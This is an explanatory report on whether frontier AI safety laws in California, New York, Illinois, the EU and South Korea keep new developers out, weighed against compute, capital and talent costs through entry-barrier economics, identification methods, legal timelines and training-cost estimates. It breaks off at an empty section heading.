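# Separating regulatory barriers from compute, capital and talent barriers to frontier AI entry

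## What does it mean to say that regulation keeps new developers out?

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Training such a model takes enormous computing power ("compute"), a great deal of money and scarce researchers, and few companies have done it. Since 2025, some of these developers have also had legal safety duties. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes these laws in *Regulating the Frontier* as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

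Economists call something a "barrier to entry" if it keeps a new company out of a market or makes entering costlier. Critics of AI safety rules say the rules are such a barrier and shield the companies already at the frontier (incumbents) from those trying to reach it (entrants). Entrenchment here means a lasting increase in that protection. The claim is hard to check because the rules arrived in the same few years that compute, capital and talent became much more expensive. If few new developers appear, the rules, the higher costs or both could be the reason.

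### The claim and the usual reply

The best-known version of this argument comes from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in startups and so has a stake in the answer. *The Little Tech Agenda*, by its founders Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), called bad government policy "the #1 threat to Little Tech", their name for startups as opposed to the Big Tech incumbents. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, by the firm's Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), argued that testing procedures, impact assessments, compelled disclosures and audits may hardly trouble a company with hundreds of lawyers, but a startup often has no general counsel and must divert money and people from its product to comply. A startup also can't easily keep its product out of one state or pass the cost on to customers. Open-source developers are in an even harder position, since anyone may deploy their models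 anywhere.

Others focus on incumbents' intentions. In October 2025 the White House AI czar, David Sacks, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state rules that were damaging startups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines regulatory capture as an industry co-opting regulation to put private welfare ahead of public welfare. Sacks was still making the charge in August 2026, when he said that Anthropic wants rules that only Anthropic could easily meet, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

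Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI developer Cohere, has a different complaint. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few Silicon Valley companies writing them. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published in September 2026, he calls this arrangement a cartel. The essay's main precedent is credit rating. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission designated three firms whose bond ratings would count under its capital rules, and it never published criteria for a fourth to qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still three. This is a good example of a barrier built by a regulator, but that barrier was a closed list of approved firms. A duty to publish a safety framework is a much weaker barrier, because any company can write one.

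The concern that regulation would keep new developers out predates the rules. In 2023 the investors Bill Gurley and Marc Andreessen were already warning of regulatory capture in AI. Fortune (2023) set their warnings beside remarks that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made to lawmakers that May. Altman said OpenAI did not want to slow down smaller startups or open-source efforts, but that they would still have to "comply with things".

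Defenders of the current laws usually answer that the laws spare small companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this argument about California's SB 53 a week after Sacks's post, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He said the law's drafters had aimed it at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and left startups out, as The Decoder reported. An earlier draft set the threshold at $100 million. According to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators raised it to meet opponents' concerns and also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. A smaller company that trains a model above the law's compute threshold still has some lighter duties, but the heavier ones fall on the large companies that the law supposedly protects.

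Defenders also answer that compute and money keep entrants out anyway. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued, before any of these laws existed, that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several. Building a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Most AI startups instead buy access to somebody else's model, as Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* explains. Perault and Ramaswamy do not dispute this. They say that data, compute and talent are already high barriers, and argue that regulatory costs add to them.

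The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests, and they disagree partly because they are discussing different laws. Two of Perault and Ramaswamy's main examples, California's AB 1018 and Colorado's SB 205, deal with discrimination by algorithms and have little to do with frontier safety, so an exemption in SB 53 doesn't address complaints about them. The point about compute is also weaker than it looks, because a company that can barely afford its chips may be the one that a modest further cost would stop.

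### How a rule could protect incumbents

The simplest mechanism is a fixed cost, which is about the same for companies of any size. Suppose a rule costs every developer $2 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, but 10% of the budget for a startup that has $20 million to spend. Perault, who spent more than eight years at Meta, told Lawfare that large and small companies do not bear compliance costs in the same way. Perault and Ramaswamy cite evidence for this from privacy law. In one study, small companies' profits fell by 12% after the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), while large companies' profits fell by less than 5%. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, agree that fixed compliance costs tend to burden smaller firms more, but caution against generalizing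 from the GDPR to all technology regulation.

Delay can keep new developers out in the same way. A startup that has hired researchers and rented chips pays for both while it waits for permission to sell, and it may run out of money first. But sometimes the company that is ahead waits longer. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen note that the first company to take a new category of medical device through US approval spends about a third longer there than the companies that follow. A frontier AI incumbent is often in that first company's position. Laws that centre on disclosure should also cause less delay than a licence requirement would.

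Legal uncertainty can keep companies out even when the eventual rule is light. McAfee and Mialon (2004), in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, explain that a company has good reason to delay entry if it must invest a large sum it cannot recover without knowing what the market will look like. Waiting will bring information, and investing now gives up the option to wait. Sunk costs and uncertainty can together deter entry even when neither would alone. For AI, this means that an unclear rule deters entry more when chips are expensive, so the combined effect of the regulatory and compute barriers is not simply the sum of their separate effects.

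Incumbents may also create such costs on purpose. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, pointed out that a dominant firm can profit by raising its competitors' costs, and that this often works better than a price war. In a price war, the large firm loses money now in the hope of profits later. When its rivals' costs rise, they cut output at once, and the dominant firm can immediately raise its price or take a larger share, even if every rival survives. The paper's examples include a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm, and an industry-wide wage contract that hit labour-intensive small firms harder than their capital-intensive large competitor.

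Their model has one dominant firm with market share σ and a fringe of small firms that take the market price as given. Let a rule raise the fringe's marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, by ΔMC_F, and the dominant firm's average cost by ΔAC_D. The fringe then supplies less and the price goes up. How far it goes up depends on how readily customers give up buying (the elasticity of demand, ε) and how strongly the fringe's output responds to price (the elasticity of supply, ε_s). The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost, which works out as:

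ΔMC_F / ΔAC_D > 1 + ε / [(1 − σ) × ε_s]

If a dominant firm has half the market, with ε = 1 and ε_s = 2, the right-hand side is 2, so the rule must raise the fringe's cost per unit by more than twice as much as it raises the dominant firm's. If customers would buy the same amount at any price, ε is zero, and the rule only has to raise the fringe's cost per unit by more than the dominant firm's.

A law that spares small companies fails this test because it raises the dominant firm's costs and hardly changes the fringe's. A safety framework is also a poor fit, because it costs about the same however many customers a model serves and so doesn't raise marginal cost. Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional theory dealt with variable costs, and their paper addresses fixed costs. Salop and Scheffman do allow for fixed costs, since a large enough rise in average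 cost makes some small firms leave and keeps others from entering. This seems the likelier route for AI safety rules, and it would show up more as fewer companies than as higher prices.

### What counts as a barrier

Economists have never agreed on what a barrier to entry is. In 1956, Joe Bain defined it as an advantage of established sellers, measured by how far those sellers can keep prices above the competitive level without attracting new firms. In 1968, George Stigler defined it more narrowly, as a cost that entrants must pay and existing firms do not. Large capital requirements are therefore a barrier for Bain, but not for Stigler if the incumbents once had to raise the same money. American courts have also disagreed, as McAfee and Mialon recount. In 1984, one court treated the need for a large capital outlay as an important barrier to competing with AT&T, and in 1986 another used Stigler's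 definition to find no barriers in health insurance.

Now take a safety test that every developer must pay for before it can sell a model. A small model from Schmalensee (2004), in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry*, shows what follows. One incumbent is in the market, customers buy a quantity Q = 1 − P at price P, production costs nothing once a firm is set up, and each entrant must first sink an amount F. Firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Then N entrants can come in at a profit if

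F < 1 / (N + 2)²

The formula does not include the incumbent's past spending. That money cannot be recovered, so it does not affect whether anyone else enters the market.

Suppose F is 0.05. The market has room for two entrants, because the limit is 0.0625 for two and 0.04 for three. With the incumbent, that makes three firms, and the price is 1/4. A safety test that costs 0.02 raises F to 0.07, which leaves room for only one entrant and raises the price by a third, to 1/3. Bain would call the test a barrier, but Stigler would not if the incumbent had paid the same 0.02. A test costing 0.01 would have changed nothing, because F would be 0.06, still under the limit for two entrants. Whether a compliance cost keeps anyone out therefore depends on how close the entrants' other costs already are to the limit.

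McAfee, Mialon and Michael Williams tried to settle the dispute by defining several kinds of barrier. An "economic" barrier, following Stigler, is a cost that entrants bear and incumbents never did. An "antitrust" barrier is a cost that delays entry and so leaves society worse off than if entry had happened immediately at the same cost. Either kind is "primary" if it deters entry by itself and "ancillary" if it only strengthens other barriers. Most criticisms of AI rules describe an ancillary antitrust barrier.

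The design of the test also changes the verdict:

| Definition | Every developer pays for the test | Models already on sale escape it | Developers below a revenue line escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bain | Barrier, if it helps incumbents keep prices up | Barrier, on the same condition | No barrier to an entrant below the line |
| Stigler; "economic" barrier | No barrier | Barrier | No barrier |
| "Antitrust" barrier | Barrier, if it delays entry and leaves society worse off | Barrier, on the same condition | None, unless the prospect of crossing the line delays entry |

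Bain's approach is more useful for a dispute about whether new developers appear. Schmalensee also favors it for antitrust policy, because entry in his model depends on what entrants must pay, not on the gap between their costs and the incumbent's. Stigler's definition better suits the complaint that a rule is unfair because incumbents established themselves before they had to pay. Neither definition settles whether a rule is bad. In Schmalensee's model, an extra entrant can even lower total welfare by duplicating the sunk cost.

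### A question that evidence can answer

The claim that "regulation keeps new developers out" is too vague to test unless it specifies a rule and a group of developers. A disclosure duty, an audit and a licence would work differently and apply to different companies. Similarly, "startups" may mean companies that want to train frontier models, companies that release smaller open models, or the far larger number that build products on a model they rent.

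Being kept out can also mean being unable to found a lab, reach the frontier, stay there or sell in a given market, and a rule may affect one of these without affecting the others. For instance, a rule with a revenue threshold exempts a lab in its first years but may begin to apply just as the lab succeeds. A costly national rule might keep a foreign developer's product out of one country without slowing the developer's research.

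Finally, to say that regulation keeps new developers out is to say that fewer enter than would have entered if the rule had not existed and all else had been the same. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so researchers use something they can observe in its place. A made-up example shows the usual ways of doing this. In 2024, founders start ten AI labs in each of two neighbouring states, East and West. At the beginning of 2025, East introduces a compulsory safety test and West does not. Chip prices rise in both states that year, and founders start six labs in East and seven in West.

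East lost four labs, but the test may not explain the whole loss. The chip price is a confounder because it rose alongside the test and also affects how many labs people start, so its effect can be mistaken for the test's. West also had the more expensive chips but no test, and it lost three labs. A difference-in-differences comparison subtracts the change in the unregulated group from the change in the regulated one: (6 − 10) − (7 − 10) = −1. By this estimate, the test left East with one fewer lab. The method assumes that East would have followed West's path without the test, and with numbers this small, a difference of one lab could easily be chance.

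If East's legislators adopted the test because labs there were already in trouble, or because the industry was booming, East and West were on different paths from the start. A natural experiment avoids this problem because an event or a legal boundary exposes some developers to a rule and spares similar ones, for reasons unrelated to their prospects. For example, a court ruling on a procedural point might bring the test into force in East alone.

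An event study uses timing instead. Suppose East's governor unexpectedly vetoes the test. If investors value East's startups more highly within two days, the veto is the likely reason, because chip prices barely move in that time. The method works only if the veto surprises investors, since those who saw it coming will have acted earlier. It also measures only what investors expect, and the labs they expect may never be founded.

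Without West, we have only East's fall from ten labs to six. If r is the effect of the test and c is the effect of the chip price, we know only that r + c = −4. The data fit equally well if the test caused all of the fall (r = −4, c = 0), none of it (r = 0, c = −4) or a quarter of it (r = −1, c = −3). More years of data do not help if the two causes always rise in proportion. If the number of new labs is a + b × R + d × C, where R is the strictness of the rules and C is the cost of chips, and C is always k times R, then the formula becomes a + (b + dk) × R. We can estimate the sum b + dk from the data, but not b and d separately. To separate them, we need a place or period in which one cause changed without the other.

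As one might already suspect from Schmalensee's numbers, a test that would have stopped nobody at 2024 chip prices might stop a lab at 2025 prices. It then makes no sense to assign the test a share of the loss, because it took both the test and the new prices to stop the lab. One can still ask how many labs East would have had at the new prices without the test, which is what a legislator would want to know.

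Real cases are messier than East and West. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen stress that regulations rarely change in isolation, and that researchers see only the startups that survived long enough to be observed. Labs that were never founded leave no record. Andreessen Horowitz's own lawyers and policy staff describe a related problem in the courts. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) write in *The Evidence Gap* that judges almost never have the data to properly weigh the costs of a state AI law against its benefits.

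### Have, will and want

People who argue about entrenchment often fail to separate three claims: that rules have entrenched incumbents, that rules will do so, and that incumbents want them to. Sacks's October 2025 post asserts both a motive (Anthropic's strategy) and a present effect (damage to startups), and evidence of the motive would not establish the damage. Perault and Ramaswamy mostly make a forecast. When they wrote, New York's governor had not yet signed the bill they were criticising.

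Much of the public argument concerns only what incumbents want. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, officials ought to ask whom it would benefit. Harrison (2025) discusses the remark in *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?*. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (2026) links the big American labs' warnings to the cheaper Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, that are reducing the labs' commercial lead. Some supporters of regulation share this suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks it foolish to say that no regulation is needed but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

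Legislators should consider a company's motives when reading its drafts, because a company that hopes to hobble its competitors will lobby for different clauses from one that does not. But motive doesn't determine a rule's effect. Lawmakers may exempt everyone an incumbent hoped to burden, and a rule it backed in good faith may shut out a competitor it had never heard of. Even if the labs did want protection from Chinese models, a state law would provide it only if it made those models harder to supply or use, which depends on whom the law binds and what it requires of them.

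## Which frontier rules are binding, on whom, and since when?

At the beginning of December 2026, developers of the most capable AI models have binding safety duties in the European Union, California and South Korea. China registers AI services under a separate system. New York and Illinois have passed laws much like California's, but they do not take effect until 1 January 2027. Much of the American argument about entrenchment is therefore about California's law, which has been in force for eleven months, and two state laws that have not yet started.

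Each law also has several dates, and a researcher who picks the wrong one may look for an effect at the wrong time. Investors may pull back as soon as a bill looks likely to pass. Companies start paying for compliance around the day the duties begin, and a regulator can fine them only once enforcement starts.

| Law | Announcement | Signature | Duties start | Enforcement starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
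| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Political agreement, December 2023 | June 2024 | 2 August 2025; for models on the market before then, 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Bill introduced 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Legislature passed it in June 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
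| Illinois SB 315 | Legislature approved it by the end of June 2026 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits 1 January 2028 | With each duty |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024 | Promulgated 21 January 2025 | 22 January 2026 | Fines only after a grace period of at least a year |

### Why published dates disagree

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), gives no start date, so the state constitution's default applies, under which an ordinary statute takes effect on the first 1 January at least 90 days after enactment. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, more than 90 days before 1 January 2026. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives the same start date. CSIS's *Toward a Federal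 Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier rules, gives January 2027, perhaps because several state agencies' first annual reports are due then.

The start date of New York's law has caused more confusion. The New York State Bar Association's *BLS EOY Wrap Up 2025* (2026) gives March 2026, and JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives 1 July 2027. The March date was correct when the Bar Association wrote, because the bill that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025 was due to take effect ninety days after becoming law, on 19 March 2026. But Hochul had also negotiated a chapter amendment with legislators, and its text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, changes the start date to 1 January 2027. She signed the amendment on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, so the older wording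 may have been in force for eight days. As late as August, KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) still described the amendment as moving through the legislature.

*Article 113, EU AI Act* originally applied the chapter on general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, but delayed Article 101, which contains the fines, until 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU changed the timetable through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, which delays the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the Omnibus does not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, told its members that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, gained its full powers on 2 August 2026.

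The EU gives older models extra time to comply, which favors incumbents because they had models on the market before August 2025 and later entrants did not. Under Stigler's definition, this would be a barrier to entry for as long as it lasts. It probably doesn't protect incumbents much, since developers replace their best models within months and each new model must comply from its release.

### Triggers, duties and penalties

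The laws cover models based on their training compute, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The thresholds are powers of ten, so a model at 10^26 FLOP took ten times as much computation to train as one at 10^25. The three American states also apply a revenue test for the heavier duties.

| Law | Lighter duties | Heavier duties | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
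|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | From about 10^23 FLOP | From 10^25 FLOP, or if the Commission designates the model | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, by type of harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Also more than $500 million in revenue | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
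| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, large developers only |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as New York | Same as New York |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Transparency duties at any size | From 10^26 FLOP, if the model also meets further criteria | No fixed period in the Act | 30 million won (roughly $20,000) |

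In California, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces that risk, how it protects the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft, and when it uses outside evaluators. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example through help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack by the model acting on its own. The developer must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and every three months it must send the state a summary of any assessments of risks from its internal use of models.

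Under SB 53, each developer chooses its own danger thresholds, and the state can penalise it for breaking its own framework. The law doesn't set a level of safety that a model must reach, and newcomers have no approval to wait for, so it is unlikely to keep them out through delay.

New York comes slightly closer to requiring a licence. From January, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement gives names, addresses, major owners and contacts, so filing it is more like registering a company than getting a drug approved. The new office can also write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so a developer cannot yet be sure what it will have to do.

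Illinois goes further by requiring outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026 despite strong opposition from the Trump administration (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check whether it has complied with the framework and transparency requirements. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. California and New York legislators also considered outside reviews but dropped them, according to CSIS.

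The EU's duties begin at much lower levels of compute. At about 10^23 FLOP, an indicative figure from Commission guidelines, a developer must prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. At 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. A Code of Practice sets out the details. Companies that decline to sign it, as Meta did, must show in some other way that they comply.

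The code also calls for outside evaluations, but CSIS describes two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if its model is similar to an existing model that is considered safe enough. An incumbent with several earlier models can probably use the similarity exception more easily than a company releasing its first. This advantage is small, and the American state laws have nothing like it.

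### One entrant, five laws

Heron, a hypothetical startup, has raised money from investors but has no revenue. In March 2027 it releases its first model, trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, worldwide.

Under California law, Heron is a frontier developer but not a large one. On or before a model's release, it must publish a transparency report with the company's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the model's intended uses and any restrictions on use. The report could fit on one page. Heron must also report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and tell its safety staff about their whistleblower rights. It does not have to produce a framework or quarterly summaries.

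SB 53 sets no fine for Heron if it fails to publish its report, because the civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. CSIS describes the law as covering only developers with revenue of at least $500 million, which overlooks the lighter duties on smaller developers like Heron. But an employee whom Heron punishes for reporting a danger can sue, and if the employee wins, the court may order Heron to pay the employee's legal fees.

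New York and Illinois ask for the same short report and for incident notices within 72 hours. Heron does not have to file a disclosure statement, pay a share of the regulators' costs or have an auditor. The penalty clause in the Illinois General Assembly's bill names only large frontier developers, as New York's does.

The EU has no such exemption for young companies. Heron's model is eleven times over the 10^25 threshold, so Heron owes the full set of duties and should have notified the Commission within two weeks of learning that it would cross the threshold. The Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so Heron could in principle be fined €15 million even though it has no turnover. Article 101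 does require fines to be proportionate. Heron can avoid these duties and fines by staying out of Europe, but it would lose its European customers.

South Korea's safety duties have no revenue exemption either. If the model meets the further criteria, Heron must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for handling incidents and report the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine would be small for a company that can afford such a training run.

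An entrant like Heron therefore faces its heaviest obligations in Europe, while the Californian law that Sacks and others attack requires very little of it. An earlier version of New York's bill would have treated Heron differently, because it applied to models above 10^26 FLOP that cost at least $100 million in compute, regardless of the developer's revenue. Most new frontier labs start out having spent heavily and sold nothing, so they meet a test based on spending but not one based on revenue.

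Heron will lose its exemption if its revenue grows enough. If it brings in $300 million in 2028 and $700 million in 2029, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2030 and must meet the full framework requirements in all three states. Illinois allows 90 days to hire an auditor, but California's statute has no grace period for the framework. Investors who look a few years ahead will count these duties as a future cost, though they begin only once the company has hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

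Some entrants never get the exemption, because the revenue test also counts revenue from any source at the developer's affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer or are under the same control. A supermarket chain that started a frontier lab would be a large frontier developer from its first training run above the compute threshold, but a startup in which the chain held a small minority stake would not.

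### How many models do the laws cover?

As of May 2026, CSIS counted three models publicly known to be above 10^26 FLOP, based on training compute estimates from the research group Epoch AI. They were xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. On this count, the EU's heavier duties cover about eighteen models, while the American laws cover three models from two developers.

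The American number is surely too low, because developers rarely publish their training compute and a list of public estimates will miss some models. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts one 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Anthropic also published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, so it evidently considers itself a large frontier developer.

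But many notable models probably do fall below the line. The fifteen or so between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP are all outside the American laws, unless the estimates of their compute are too low. CSIS also notes that more efficient methods might give smaller models frontier capabilities, which would let a developer reach the frontier without crossing the line.

The American rules may not bind the whole frontier. A company becomes a frontier developer by training one model above 10^26 FLOP, and Anthropic probably has. But the framework and the transparency reports cover only the developer's *frontier models*, as the statute defines them. If Anthropic releases a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, SB 53 requires no transparency report for it, even if it is the best model in the world and its training compute is five times the EU's threshold.

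An entrant that reached the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP would also have no obligations under the frontier laws of California, New York or Illinois, whatever its revenue. These laws could have kept a lab out only if it planned a training run above 10^26 FLOP or its investors feared stricter rules later. Cheap, capable Chinese models may also fall below the threshold. According to CSIS, New York's legislators at one point covered distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs, probably because of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They removed that clause from the final law.

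Coverage may grow. Epoch AI projects that many models will exceed any fixed threshold as compute increases, and warns that its counts will probably be too low once a threshold falls far behind the frontier. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

Meanwhile, uncertainty about coverage also distorts any attempt to measure the laws' effect. A difference-in-differences study needs to know which developers are under the law. Suppose a share p of the developers that a researcher counts as regulated are not, and a share q of those counted as unregulated are. If the law has the same true effect, τ, on every developer it covers, the comparison will on average find

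(1 − p − q) × τ

With p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, the estimated effect would be half the real one, so a finding of "no large effect" would be weak evidence that the law did nothing.

### What developers did before the laws

To measure what a rule changed, a researcher needs a period without it. Such a period is hard to find for frontier AI because many incumbents had already promised to do much of what the laws now require.

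In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House to test their models inside and outside the company before release, protect the weights, and report publicly on what the models could and could not do. They said they intended to keep these commitments until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

Twenty companies eventually signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, define what level of risk they considered intolerable, and hold back a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. The signatories included challengers such as xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, so incumbents were not the only ones to change their behaviour early.

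Many kept these promises poorly. CSIS cites a public tracker of the Seoul commitments that gave Anthropic a B– and other leading labs a C or worse. It also cites a 2025 safety index in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. California's legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

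SB 53 therefore caused much less extra work than the total it requires, at least for a company that had kept its promises. But staff numbers alone can't show how much it caused. Suppose an incumbent had ten people on its safety framework in 2025 and eleven in 2026. The law added one job if the team would otherwise have stayed at ten. If competition would otherwise have led the company to cut the team to four, the law accounts for seven of the eleven jobs. And if the company had hired some of the original ten because it expected a law, the 2025 figure already includes part of the law's effect.

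Some of the earlier duties were mandatory. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 led the Commerce Department to require reports, including safety test results, from developers training models above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. So an American developer might have had a federal reporting duty in 2024, none for most of 2025 and a California one in 2026.

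Federal policy kept changing after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In June 2026, according to CSIS, the White House set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government access to new models before release, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to government evaluations. The same month, the government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. This restricted an incumbent far more severely than a requirement to publish a safety framework. A study that only compared Anthropic before and after SB 53 took effect would wrongly attribute the directive's effects to the California law.

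## What do compute, capital and talent cost a new developer?

The final training run is the easiest cost to estimate. Heron, the startup in the earlier example, owes little under the state laws, but it still has to pay for a model that takes 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert training compute into money with this formula:

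cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the run achieves, and 3,600 converts seconds into hours. Nvidia's H100, which the industry uses as its unit of computing power, can do about 10^15 operations a second. At 25% utilisation, Heron needs about 124 million chip-hours, which cost about $250 million at $2 each. Denain and Wu allow for utilisation between 15% and 35% and prices between $1.50 and $3, so Heron might pay between $130 million and $620 million.

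### The training run and the work before it

Real runs have cost similar amounts. In April 2023, Altman said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024, used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At $2 per chip-hour, running 70,000 chips for 120 days would cost about $400 million.

The cost has not risen with every new model since then. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). At Heron's prices, such a training run costs at most about $225 million.

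Most of the compute bill comes before the final run. Developers test ideas at small scale, generate synthetic training data and train models that they never release, and some jobs fail. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu attribute only 9.6% of it to the final runs of released models. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. Heron's R&D compute would cost $2.5 billion if its final run were a tenth of the total, or $1.1 billion at MiniMax's share. These shares come from only three companies and have wide error margins, but a newcomer that budgets only for the final run will probably run out of money.

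The table shows how quickly the totals have grown. The compute figures come mostly from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) and its related datasets, which rely partly on press reports. Anthropic's 2026 figure is from the investment research site Sacra, and the venture capital figures are from KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
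| OpenAI's compute spending | – | $6.8 billion | $16 billion | $50 billion (planned) |
| Anthropic's compute spending | $0.4 billion | – | $6.8 billion | $18.8 billion (January to September) |
| OpenAI's data-centre power at year-end | 0.2 GW | 0.6 GW | 1.9 GW | – |
| Largest single data centre, in H100 equivalents | – | 100,000 | 470,000 | 760,000 (May) |
| Venture capital worldwide | $368 billion | $392 billion | $510 billion | $331 billion (January to March) |
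| Venture capital for companies raising it for the first time | $46 billion | $41 billion | $57 billion | $15 billion (January to March) |

### Getting hold of chips

A newcomer can rent compute instead of building a data centre. A one-gigawatt site costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and even OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Epoch AI also estimates that the five best-supplied labs together had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which leaves more than half outside those labs.

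Renting chips became harder in 2026. The price of a chip-hour had risen by about 30% by May, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry could not meet demand even though the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion that year. Anthropic also had to pay more, and Sacra reports that it blamed a fall in its third-quarter profit margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. Chinese developers also face American export controls on chips.

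Large developers can protect themselves by reserving computing capacity years ahead. Anthropic's amended filing for its share sale lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due within a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). A startup without revenue would struggle to get a cloud company to accept a commitment even a small fraction of that size.

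### Who gets the capital?

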